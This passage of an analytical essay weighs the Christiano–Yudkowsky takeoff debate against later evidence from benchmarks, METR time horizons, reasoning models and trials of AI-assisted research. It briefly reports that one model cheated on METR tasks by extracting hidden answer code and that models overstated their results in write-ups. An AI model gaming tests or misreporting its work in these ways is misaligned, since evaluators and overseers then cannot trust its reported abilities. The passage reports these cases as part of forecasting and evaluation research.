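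Another complaint is that the economic definition lets people deny the gradualist view credit for visible progress. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"*, a LessWrong post, discusses people who would not count ChatGPT as evidence for the gradualist view because they expect governments to keep AI out of housing and medicine. If they are right, the world could have very strong AI tools for some time without becoming much richer, and the post suggests a separate name for that outcome. AI would improve gradually but barely affect output, a pattern that *a slow takeoff might still look fast* also describes for an AI sector that grows steadily from a tiny share of the economy.

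Christiano's forecast about output is still a real prediction, and a year of very fast growth would be hard for Yudkowsky to explain. But given these objections, ordinary growth in 2026 does not show that AI is weak or that a dangerous system is far away. Observers have to measure what the systems can do to see whether their abilities are advancing gradually or in leaps.

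## Benchmark trends and sudden changes in what models can do

Readers of the 2021 conversations argued in the comments about how to measure a model's abilities, and their main example was GPT-3. Matthew Barnett, who wrote forecasting questions about AI, posted a graph of progress on Penn Treebank, a collection of English text long used to test language models. GPT-3 beat the trend, but Barnett thought ordinary progress would have reached the same score in one or two more years. He suggested that the model got so much attention because OpenAI was good at marketing, though he later took back the word "marketing".

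The graph showed how well each model predicts text. A language model gives a probability to every possible next word. Its prediction error is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of this error. If a model always gives the right word a probability of 1/20, its error is ln 20, or about 3.0, and its perplexity is 20, the same as guessing among 20 equally likely words. On Penn Treebank, GPT-2 had a perplexity of about 36 and GPT-3 had 20.5.

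Gwern, a pseudonymous writer who had followed language models closely, replied that GPT-3 mattered because it could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, without further training, and that its impact had nothing to do with this number. Gwern asked who in 2018 had looked at the curve and predicted that this ability would appear in a model about ten times larger than GPT-2. Barnett couldn't name anyone, but he said this was a far more specific question than whether models would reach GPT-3's measured level. He also found it a bit suspicious that the quantity that changed smoothly was easy to measure while the one that jumped was not.

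Another commenter, Edouard Harris, answered that arithmetic is easy to measure and that GPT-3's scores on it had jumped too. OpenAI's second-largest version of GPT-3, with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), solved two-digit additions and subtractions only about half the time and other arithmetic less than 10% of the time. The full model, with 175 billion parameters, solved every two-digit addition and 80% of three-digit additions.

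Yudkowsky sided with Gwern. He said people want to know when humans will land on the moon, not whether brain sizes stayed on trend, and he compared the gradualist argument to a shell game. Christiano replied that forecasters usually extrapolate results on the tasks they care about, not perplexity, and that he would happily predict those results.

### How smooth progress produces a jump

If all 20 steps of a task must succeed, and each succeeds independently with the same probability, the chance of completing the task is that probability raised to the 20th power.

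| Accuracy per step | Chance of completing all 20 steps |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Accuracy per step is an underlying metric, a quantity that tends to change smoothly. Finishing the task is a surface capability, something people can see the system do. Between the second row and the last, accuracy per step rises by only nine percentage points, but the model goes from usually failing the task to usually finishing it.

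Someone who knew the number of steps could have forecast the rise. If a task has 20 steps and the error rate per step starts at 10% and halves every year, the completion rate rises from 12% to 36%, 60% and 78% over three years. Perplexity alone would not have been enough, because it does not measure how many steps a task has or how reliable each one is. Gwern complained that in 2020 nobody had more than the perplexity curve to forecast from.

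Christiano had already allowed for this in September, when he said that results on hard problems would stay flat for a while and then rise, so forecasters should measure performance over a range of difficulties. Yudkowsky's argument about thresholds also fits the example, since often only complete success counts in the outside world, as when one fatal mistake in a twenty-line program stops it from running.

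### Emergent abilities and the choice of metric

The first large body of evidence came from BIG-bench, a collection of 204 tasks from hundreds of researchers, including arithmetic, chess and humor. In November 2021, a commenter called RomanS reported preliminary results in which the average score grew with the logarithm of model size up to about ten billion parameters, and much faster after that. Scores on some tasks went from almost zero to nearly human. Lukas Finnveden replied that contributors had probably chosen tasks that small models could not do, which would make the average rise faster at larger sizes. The full paper, *Beyond the Imitation Game* (2022), found that performance mostly improved gradually on tasks relying on knowledge, while sudden improvement was common on tasks with several steps or all-or-nothing scoring.

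In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues at Google and elsewhere popularized the term "emergent" for abilities that appear suddenly. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. One commenter in 2021 had guessed that researchers would find at least two such sharp changes in 2022 and at least 100 by 2030. Wei had listed 137 emergent abilities by November 2022.

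Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring created most of these jumps. More than 92% of the emergent abilities on BIG-bench appeared under two metrics. One gave credit only for an exactly correct answer, and the other only if the model ranked the right option first. When they rescored arithmetic by GPT-3 family models according to how much of each answer was wrong, the improvement became smooth. With more test questions, they found that small models that had seemed to have no ability did slightly better than chance. They also made image-recognition networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by scoring them more harshly.

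Wei answered that someone who asks a model to add two numbers wants the right total, and a close answer is of little use. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) also found that some jumps remain when the scoring gives partial credit. They trained models of several sizes and compared them by prediction error instead of size. On several tests, scores stayed near chance until the error fell below a certain level and then began to rise.

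Researchers have been able to forecast these changes only partly. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final prediction error from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its computing power, and its success on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth. But on one test, larger models had been getting worse at judging decisions by what people knew beforehand instead of by the outcome, and GPT-4 abruptly reversed the trend. Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reviewed earlier results in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) and found that a simple linear relation between prediction error and task performance fitted well in only 39% of cases.

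Chance in training partly explains sudden jumps in what models can do. Rosie Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained small networks many times from different random starting points. At a given size, some runs learned the task and others did not. The share of successful runs rose steadily as the networks grew, but a graph with only one run at each size can still show a sudden jump. Companies usually train their largest model only once, so they see only one of the possible results at that size.

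Gwern was therefore right that a smooth error curve can't predict which abilities will appear or when. But this is only weak evidence for a core of generality. In Wei's examples, three-digit arithmetic appeared in models trained with about a hundredth of the computing power needed to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. If the models had found the core, such abilities should have appeared at more similar amounts of computing power. Yudkowsky could answer that he never thought these systems had found it.

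### Trends over time

On 21 September 2021, Cotra suggested that strong upward breaks in benchmark trends should count as evidence for Yudkowsky's view, even if he would not bet on a particular break. She thought breaks in the relation between model size and performance would be especially strong evidence. Progress over calendar time also depends on how quickly companies increase their spending, so a trend over time could steepen without any new idea.

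The best-known trend over time comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures the difficulty of tasks, mostly in software, by how long skilled people take to do them. METR then fits a curve to each model's success rate and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, called its time horizon. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take an expert about two hours, and the AI itself usually works several times faster.

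METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a different growth rate depending on where the trend starts. The last column below extends each trend to April 2026 from Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 5.3 hours in November 2025.

| Models released since | Doubling time | Growth per year | Expected horizon in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | about 9 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 7 times | about 11 hours |
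| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | about 15 hours |

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced that April, had a horizon of at least 16 hours, according to the technology news site The Decoder. In the roughly four and a half months between the two models, the best horizon grew by at least as much as it would have in ten months at the old rate. That puts Mythos Preview about six months further ahead of the old trend, which is less than Barnett's figure of one or two years for GPT-3. Other releases have hardly stood out. METR described GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI's coding model of November 2025, as an on-trend improvement.

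Horizons this long are hard to measure because only five of METR's 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more. The newsletter Understanding AI pointed out that METR's uncertainty interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein described the measurement as "extremely noisy."

The scoring rules can matter even more. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's horizon is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. How testers treat cheating could therefore produce, by itself, an apparent leap of more than four and a half doublings, equal to about 13 months of progress at the fastest rate in the table and two and a half years at the slowest.

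The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

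The scale may still exaggerate how much progress sped up. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4o had a horizon of about 6 minutes in May 2024 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of 60 minutes in February 2025, so much of that tenfold gain fell in the easy range. The acceleration looks smaller above that range but does not disappear, since the horizon rose from 60 minutes to 320 between February and November 2025, doubling about every 113 days.

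A broader measure also shows faster progress. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks in its Capabilities Index by estimating each test's difficulty and each model's ability, which puts old and new models on one scale. In December 2025, Epoch found that the best score had risen by about 8 points a year until roughly April 2024 and by about 15 points a year since. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports a later acceleration at Anthropic, though METR could not establish the cause.

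Scores on FrontierMath, Epoch's collection of very hard mathematics problems, seem at first to show a leap. The best models solved under 2% of the problems when the benchmark came out in November 2024. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved about 40% in December 2025, and Benjamin Todd put the best score at 94% by September 2026. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports a rise on the hardest tier from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026.

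Percentages make the middle of such a curve look steep, so it helps to convert them into odds, the number of problems solved for each one unsolved. On the main benchmark, the odds grew about 1.3-fold a month over the first 13 months and about 1.4-fold a month over the next nine. The comparison is rough because Epoch has revised some of the problems, but it suggests a fairly steady pace.

The largest apparent jump on FrontierMath came in December 2024, when OpenAI announced that its model o3 had scored 25%. At the earlier pace of 1.3 points a month, that would have been about ten months' progress in one month. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch tested the public version and measured about 10%, close to the trend.

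The clearest change since 2021 is a steeper slope. By Cotra's standard this favors Yudkowsky. But it is only weak evidence, because Christiano also expected progress to speed up as AI became more useful and investment grew. An observer who gave a doubling of the pace a 40% chance on Yudkowsky's view and a 25% chance on Christiano's would count it as about 0.7 bits of evidence for Yudkowsky's view.

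### Reasoning models and model size

Christiano agreed with Cotra that any big break in the relation between model size and performance would be significant evidence. His example was a change in algorithms that improved performance on an economically valuable task as much as making the model ten times larger. He was prepared for perhaps one innovation of that size in any important task, if most of the progress still came from elsewhere.

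The strongest candidate for a sudden change is OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, which was the first widely used reasoning model. Reasoning models write out a long chain of working before they answer. Developers train them by reinforcement learning, which has the model attempt many problems and strengthens whatever led to correct answers. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for strong secondary-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems on its first attempt, compared with 12% for GPT-4o.

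OpenAI did not publish the sizes of these models, but the Chinese company DeepSeek gave a cleaner comparison in January 2025. It applied reinforcement learning to a finished language model without changing the network's size or design. The model's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 71%, which would appear as a vertical line on a graph of performance against model size. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that reasoning training improved performance on some benchmarks about as much as a tenfold increase in computing power, which roughly meets Christiano's standard for significant evidence.

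The improvement looks smoother when the graph includes the new inputs. OpenAI's results rose steadily as it used more computing power for reinforcement learning and as it let the model think for longer. An important precursor came in 2022, when Wei and colleagues showed that including examples of written-out working in the prompt raised the score of Google's largest language model on school mathematics problems from 18% to 57%. Anyone following that work knew that models did better when they reasoned in steps, though few predicted how much training would increase the benefit.

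The breadth of the improvement also matters, because Christiano had allowed for one large innovation per task, and this one helped with mathematics, programming and science together. It has helped much less with tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes some of the new tests, which included longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

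That unevenness is hard to explain if reasoning models came from the discovery of a core of generality, which should have improved judgment along with mathematics. They are better described as a large innovation that improved a wide but limited range of abilities. The break in the trend when they appeared favors Yudkowsky's view, but their later improvement looks more like progress in the industry Christiano described.

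### Speed through the human range

On the first evening, Christiano said that Yudkowsky's view seemed to imply AI would go quickly from much worse than humans to much better, whereas Christiano himself expected it to move slowly through the human range on many tasks. A week later, Yudkowsky made what he called a weak prediction that the time between an AI first becoming competent at a narrow task and surpassing the best humans would keep getting shorter, as it had from chess to Go.

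Christiano accepted the topic at once and proposed measuring how long AI takes to go from the level of a weak human to that of a strong one. He noted that chess and Go programs had taken decades to get from strong amateur to champion, and expected the next tasks to take years. Yudkowsky thought that someone might collect the data and find the times shrinking, as he had predicted, and that Christiano would then project the new trend forward.

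Results in programming contests have matched what both men expected. In February 2022, DeepMind's AlphaCode performed at about the level of the median competitor on the contest site Codeforces. In September 2025, an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems at the world finals for university teams, where the best human team solved 11. This progress took about three and a half years, while chess programs took about thirty to go from the level of a club player (Mac Hack in 1967) to beating the world champion (Deep Blue in 1997).

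General-purpose models crossed most of the range even faster. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, released in May 2024, outperformed only 11% of Codeforces competitors, while o1 outperformed 89% and o3 99.8%. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, seven months after releasing GPT-4o.

These times are short enough to count against the view that AI would stay at human level for long in every field. They count less against Christiano, who had already said "years rather than decades". A steady, gradual trend can also take models through the human range quickly. If the strongest programmers can handle tasks ten times as long as the weakest can, a model needs 3.3 doublings of its time horizon to get from one level to the other. That takes about 21 months when the horizon doubles every 196 days, and less than ten months when it doubles every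 89.

Contests also cover only a small part of a programmer's job. Christiano suggested using pay as a scale, from engineers who earn $50,000 a year to those who earn $500,000. Yudkowsky expected that once AI was replacing most of the lower-paid programmers, it would soon replace most of the higher-paid ones. Employers have not yet replaced most of the lower-paid group, so this test has hardly begun. It would be more informative than contests because professional work includes open-ended judgment, which models are still poor at.

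### Whether more layers were enough

Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether overcoming one of GPT-3's weaknesses would require a major change in architecture. Christiano felt that GPT-3 often did not really understand what was going on, and he expected this weakness to fade well before the end. He thought adding layers to the network and perhaps changing the loss, the quantity that training is meant to reduce, would be enough. Yudkowsky agreed that the weakness would go away, but only after a big architectural innovation. He thought GPT-6 or a similar model might seem as smart as a human in an hour-long test, and predicted that a model that passed would have at least one major architectural difference from GPT-3.

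To make this testable, Yudkowsky offered to say in advance which changes he would call large. Christiano listed several:

- **Longer memory.** Christiano proposed looking up relevant passages from a much longer text. Yudkowsky said a context three times as long would be no big deal, but one 100 times as long would be a large change.
- **Mixture of experts.** This design splits a network into parts and uses only a few of them for each word. Yudkowsky was tempted to call the change small, though he admitted that in one sense it moved quite far from simply stacking layers.
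- **Internal random actions trained by reinforcement learning.** Yudkowsky was not sure he was imagining this correctly, but said it sounded large.

All three have some counterpart in later models. GPT-3 could take in about 2,000 tokens, or pieces of words, at once, while Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could take in a million in 2024, about 500 times as many. DeepSeek's reasoning model used a mixture of experts. The last item resembles how reasoning models generate their intermediate words partly at random, with reinforcement learning making the useful choices more likely. However, Christiano was probably imagining actions inside the network, whereas a reasoning model takes its steps by writing text.

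By his own ratings, Yudkowsky can fairly claim at least one large change, but his standard was easy to meet. Christiano observed that, by that standard, big changes were already happening more than once a year. Yudkowsky replied that big changes are easy to find but seldom bring big improvements. He conceded that the prediction was hard to bet on, because developers would include any useful innovation in the next GPT whether or not it supplied what was missing.

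Reinforcement learning fits Christiano's forecast better in one respect, because it is close to the change of loss he had allowed for. DeepSeek kept the network and changed what the training rewarded, from predicting the next word to reaching a correct answer. But the resulting model can work through a problem for thousands of words, which GPT-3 could not do, and Yudkowsky had said the crucial change would let a system "do a different thing". The evidence favors Christiano if "architecture" means the design of the network, but it is more evenly balanced if the word covers everything about how a system solves problems.

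Making models larger was still improving them when developers turned to reasoning. In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, then its largest model, which relied mainly on more of the older kind of training. It scored 37% on the AIME, compared with 9% for GPT-4o in the same set of results. The much smaller reasoning model o3-mini scored 87%. Yudkowsky's early sign, that GPT-style systems would stop improving with size, had therefore not appeared, although developers had found a more efficient way to improve them.

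Nobody knows how far models would have improved through size alone, because companies have little reason to build one large enough to find out. Christiano described the same difficulty in 2021 with the LSTM, an older type of network. Careful tuning might have kept its performance closer to that of the transformer, the design behind GPT-3, but few people would pay for the experiment once the transformer worked better.

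## AI research done by AI as an early test

Revenue and benchmark scores show how useful AI has become, but the speed of a takeoff depends on how much AI helps to build better AI. On 14 September 2021 Christiano predicted that this help would grow gradually before it became overwhelming. Yudkowsky would not have been surprised by a powerful prototype whose earlier versions had automated little AI research, either because they were bad at it or because large companies had not adopted them. If someone could measure AI's contribution to AI research every year, it should rise steadily on Christiano's view but could stay small until shortly before the end on Yudkowsky's.

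### Doubling the pace of research

Christiano started with programming. He expected "crappy coding assistants, and then slightly less crappy coding assistants" to make coding much faster well before any takeover. He thought OpenAI's Codex, then about a month old, was still not useful. Yudkowsky thought Codex had appeared suddenly at a surprisingly high level, and expected more jumps.

Christiano added that at some point an AI system would make humans and AI together twice as good at improving AI. From then on, the doublings would come faster and faster, as in his crossover model.

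Yudkowsky asked what would fulfill Christiano's prediction. His example was a narrow program that designs a better chip layout, which lets researchers write a paper in one month instead of two. Christiano answered that the whole field would have to move twice as fast. Yudkowsky asked whether this included the journal editors who approve the papers. Christiano said he meant total output after all practical delays, so if human gatekeepers always held the work back, his prediction would be wrong.

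Yudkowsky also doubted that anyone could measure the speed of AI progress, and asked what the vertical axis on a graph of it would be. He had a rough feeling that AI had moved faster from 2015 to 2017 than from 2018 to 2020, but he couldn't say what exactly had moved faster. Christiano suggested tracking how quickly the computing power needed for a given task falls. Yudkowsky said this would be "cool to measure" but not obviously relevant to anything important.

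Even a good measurement might give little warning if Yudkowsky is right about feedback. Christiano had argued in his essay that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky replied with the example of a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron produces an average of 0.999 neutrons in the next generation, the reaction has almost died out after 10,000 generations. If the average is 1.001, there are about 22,000 times as many neutrons as at the start. If improvements to AI lead to further improvements in the same way, researchers could measure almost the same contribution from AI just before and just after the threshold, although only the system past the threshold would take off.

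In Christiano's model, by contrast, human researchers are already making fast progress when AI takes over from them.

### What can be checked

Several statements from the September 2021 conversations can now be compared with events:

- **Faster coding.** Christiano expected a very significant speed-up before the end. Cotra asked Yudkowsky whether coding models would first make programmers two or four times as productive, but he gave no figure.
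- **Spending.** Yudkowsky described a world in which things "feel crazy" less than four years before the end. Christiano said that by crazy he would mean something like hundreds of billions of dollars of spending at Google on automating AI research.
- **Automated researchers.** Christiano did not expect AI that could do the machine-learning experiments of 2020 without human input until world output had doubled in four years. He allowed that such things might appear at the beginning of those four years.
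- **A company automating itself.** He also ruled out, before that doubling, giant projects in which Google automates Google without large effects on the outside economy.

The last two predictions are the riskiest for Christiano because they rule out two events before the four-year doubling of world output begins. Output is still growing at its ordinary rate, so if either event has already happened, it counts against him unless the doubling has just begun.

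### Why faster coding is not the same as faster research

Suppose AI makes 60% of the work on a project ten times faster and leaves the other 40% unchanged. A project that used to take 100 days now takes 40 + 6 = 46 days, so it is about 2.2 times faster overall. Even if AI did its 60% instantly, the project would still take 40 days, a speed-up of only 2.5 times. The table gives the overall speed-up for other cases.

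| Share of the work that speeds up | That share is twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| 60% | 1.4 times | 2.2 times | 2.5 times |
| 90% | 1.8 times | 5.3 times | 10 times |

These shares refer to working time and can differ greatly from shares of code. If researchers spend 30% of their time coding and AI writes 90% of the code, AI does 27% of the work. The whole job is then at most 1.4 times as fast, and the speedup is smaller if people spend time checking the AI's code.

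The calculation assumes that people keep doing the same mix of tasks. In practice they do more of the tasks that have become easier, which can add value not counted in the table. However, researchers also have to wait for experiments to run, and faster programming does not increase the supply of chips. To find out which parts of the work still limit the pace of research, Epoch AI divided a frontier company's research into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. Estimating an overall speed-up from such ratings would also require knowing how much time each task takes.

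### Trials with programmers

METR, the nonprofit that also measures time horizons, published the best-known trial of AI coding tools in July 2025. It recruited 16 experienced programmers who worked on large open-source projects they knew well, and randomly assigned each of their 246 tasks to allow or forbid AI. The programmers took 19% longer when AI was allowed. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

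METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and more people, and reported the results in February 2026. Programmers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, while new recruits took about 4% less. Both estimates were uncertain enough that AI might have had no effect. METR thought they were probably too low, because some programmers refused to join a study that would make them work without AI, and others held back the tasks for which they most wanted it.

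METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids this problem by giving every participant an AI. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster. The pilot randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The speed-up over working without AI may be larger, since this figure compares two AI models. But the pilot tested only one task with an easily measured goal, the sort of work on which models do best.

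The first trial fits Christiano's prediction of poor assistants followed by better ones. It also shows why he was right to ask about total output, because the programmers badly misjudged their own speed.

### What the laboratories report

Google said in October 2024 that AI wrote more than a quarter of its new code. By January 2026, Anthropic put its company-wide share at 70% to 90%. *Automating AI Research* (May 2026), an issue of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI, described engineers who increasingly let AI write tests and check code as well. Clark concluded that AI had automated a major component of AI research and was speeding up everyone who worked on it.

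The companies estimate smaller speedups than the share of their code written by AI might suggest. In an August 2025 Anthropic survey, staff said they used Claude in about 60% of their work and were about 50% more productive. If both figures are right, they did the tasks in that 60% a little over twice as fast. Staff also said that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have been done otherwise. Some of the gain was therefore extra work, such as small tools that nobody had had time to build, which may have done little to speed up development of the next model.

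When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, its technical staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive as they would have been without it. Anthropic judged that this gain would have to be roughly ten times larger to double the overall pace of progress. Both figures are impressions, and METR's first trial gives a reason to distrust them. Even if they are accurate, they fall short of the doubling that Christiano described.

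### AI that designs experiments

Choosing good experiments is a different skill from writing code, and it determines how much researchers learn from a limited number of chips. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill on eight AI research problems, including selecting training data and fine-tuning models. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted their results. A second AI agent, the same in every run, wrote the code and ran the experiments. Each run could use one Nvidia H100 chip for 40 hours. At least two of 24 recruited human experts attempted each problem under the same conditions, and the best attempt served as the standard.

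Claude Opus 5.5 did better than this standard. It was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time (uncertainty interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then.

That looks like a strong upward trend break, which Cotra had suggested should count in Yudkowsky's favor. But Jaffe and Sherburn also compared the models' final scores with the experts', regardless of how quickly the models reached them. By this measure the models have improved at a steady rate since 2023, doubling every 14.6 months. Both results can be true because later experiments in a run usually bring smaller gains. A model that finishes only slightly above an expert may have passed the expert's final score much earlier, so a modest improvement in results can appear as a large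 saving in computing time.

The choice between these measures affects forecasts of takeoff. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the faster trend into a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, the estimated probability that better research judgment alone would set off runaway improvement rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They called this substitution naive. It assumes that the trend continues and that the eight problems represent research at leading laboratories, although the problems were designed to give quick, easily checked feedback.

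When the goal is less well defined, AI does much worse. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two good unpublished papers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power for each question. They did all the engineering without human help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a post about the same two cases, argues that tests with easily checked answers had encouraged talk of imminent self-improving AI even though such tests leave out much of what researchers do.

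Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) tested whether two models could devise a training method as good as a recent human one that they had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated what they had done in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the human method and still fell short of it.

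Judging ideas is also hard for current models. Anthropic collected 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and recorded which one in each pair experienced researchers preferred. Fable 5 agreed with them 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and human researchers would agree about 77% of the time. This doesn't necessarily contradict the TasteVal result, because TasteVal fixed the problem in advance and told the model its score after each experiment. In Anthropic's test, the model had to decide what was worth studying before anyone had tried it.

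### Speed inside a laboratory

None of these experiments measures how fast a whole company's research is moving. In its September evaluation of Opus 5.5, METR (2026) asked whether AI had already dramatically accelerated research at Anthropic during the model's development, or would do so now. One of the five tests was a restricted version of a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. In its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, also based on work from September, METR (2026) found a substantial improvement over Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR was uncertain, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

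Google has not reported such a system either. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, Google DeepMind's documentation for Gemini 4 Argon states that the model has reached neither Google's warning level for automating AI research nor its warning level for accelerating it.

The closest to a direct test of Christiano's prediction is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had access to much internal information, but Anthropic could remove anything confidential before publication. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR was free to publish its broadest conclusions about risk. METR added that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very unsure how to combine it.

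This partly supports Yudkowsky's doubts about measurement. Five years after he asked what the vertical axis would be, people with access to a leading laboratory's records still found it hard to determine how fast its research was moving. But Christiano was right that the question is meaningful, since evaluators and companies now treat a large acceleration as a specific event to watch for.

### Which view the results favor

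Both views allowed coding assistants to improve gradually, so Christiano earns only a little credit for having made the more definite forecast.

The spending condition has not clearly been met. Alphabet, Google's parent company, planned to invest roughly $180 billion in 2026, but its data centers also serve search, advertising and cloud customers. Outsiders cannot tell how much of that money goes toward automating AI research.

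The evidence is worse for Christiano's statement about automated researchers. In TasteVal, AI agents designed, coded, ran and interpreted experiments on training language models, with no person involved. If "ML experiments from 2020" means work of that kind, AI can already do it, while the world economy is growing by about 3% a year. If Christiano meant researchers who could also choose the questions and produce publishable findings, the two rejected papers suggest that they do not exist yet. On the first reading, he could still be right if world output doubled by around 2030, but growth would have to rise to 19% a year almost immediately.

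Yudkowsky had not predicted capable automated researchers in an ordinary economy either, since he expected AI to be "still pretty partial" as the end approached. An observer might say that this combination had a 20% chance under Yudkowsky's view and a 10% chance under Christiano's, which would put Yudkowsky ahead by one bit.

The prediction about a company automating itself is harder to score. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and AI already writes most of Anthropic's code. These projects are large, but the companies also sell the same tools to everyone else. Christiano expected this overlap because he thought it unlikely that technology good enough to improve AI would be useless for other machine learning work, "since it's all the same stuff". OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue is large for such a young industry, but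 only about 0.1% of world output. Christiano never set a threshold for a big outside effect, so it is unclear whether this revenue counts as one.

Christiano also said he would feel he was in Yudkowsky's world if AI looked very smart but added little value. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. This is the kind of mismatch Christiano described, but a mild one, because customers still pay tens of billions of dollars a year for these models.

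The two views would be easier to tell apart around the time AI doubles the pace of research. Suppose outside evaluators found that AI made a laboratory's research 1.3 times faster with one model, 1.6 times with the next and twice as fast with the one after. Progress would then resemble Christiano's forecast, and he would expect the pace to double again within about six months. If a single new model instead took the laboratory from a 1.3-times speed-up to full automation, the evidence would favor Yudkowsky's view. Outsiders could track these changes only if the laboratories let evaluators publish the numbers.

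## Past breakthroughs that both sides claimed as evidence

When Christiano and Yudkowsky could not find future events on which their forecasts differed, they kept returning to past ones. Christiano's essay had asked people who expect a sudden takeoff for their best historical examples. In the two men's log of 14 September, Yudkowsky answered with a list that included humans and chimpanzees, nuclear weapons, the Wright brothers, AlphaGo, the transformer and AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Christiano replied that evening that Yudkowsky was greatly overestimating the jump in Go.

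### AlphaGo and AlphaZero

AlphaGo beat the European Go champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in March 2016. In 2017 DeepMind described a much stronger version that had learned only by playing against itself. Christiano called it AlphaZero, although the paper he cited used the name AlphaGo Zero.

Go players measure a difference in strength in stones, meaning the number of extra stones the weaker player needs on the board at the start to make the games even. The Elo system, which comes from chess, gives each player a rating. A player rated d points higher than an opponent should win a share of games equal to 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)). A lead of 200 points means winning about 76% of games, and 400 points about 91%. DeepMind counted 230 Elo points as one stone.

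When Christiano and colleagues resumed the argument on 21 September, he first measured progress in Go by stones. Go programs had gained about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015, and by 2012 the best of them played like strong amateurs. The AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui about four years later was four or five stones stronger, with one of those stones coming from more computing power during play. This gain almost exactly matched the earlier trend. The best humans were only another stone or two ahead, so Christiano did not think beating them was much of a discontinuity.

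AlphaZero was about eight stones stronger than AlphaGo, which put it seven to ten stones ahead of the trend. Christiano attributed three of those stones to computing power and concluded that DeepMind was five or six years ahead of schedule.

Two and a half hours later he repeated the calculation in Elo points and got a larger answer. Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year, and AlphaZero stood about 3,200 points above the programs of 2012. At that rate the gain would have taken 3,200 / 200 = 16 years, but it took about five, so AlphaZero was 11 years ahead of the trend.

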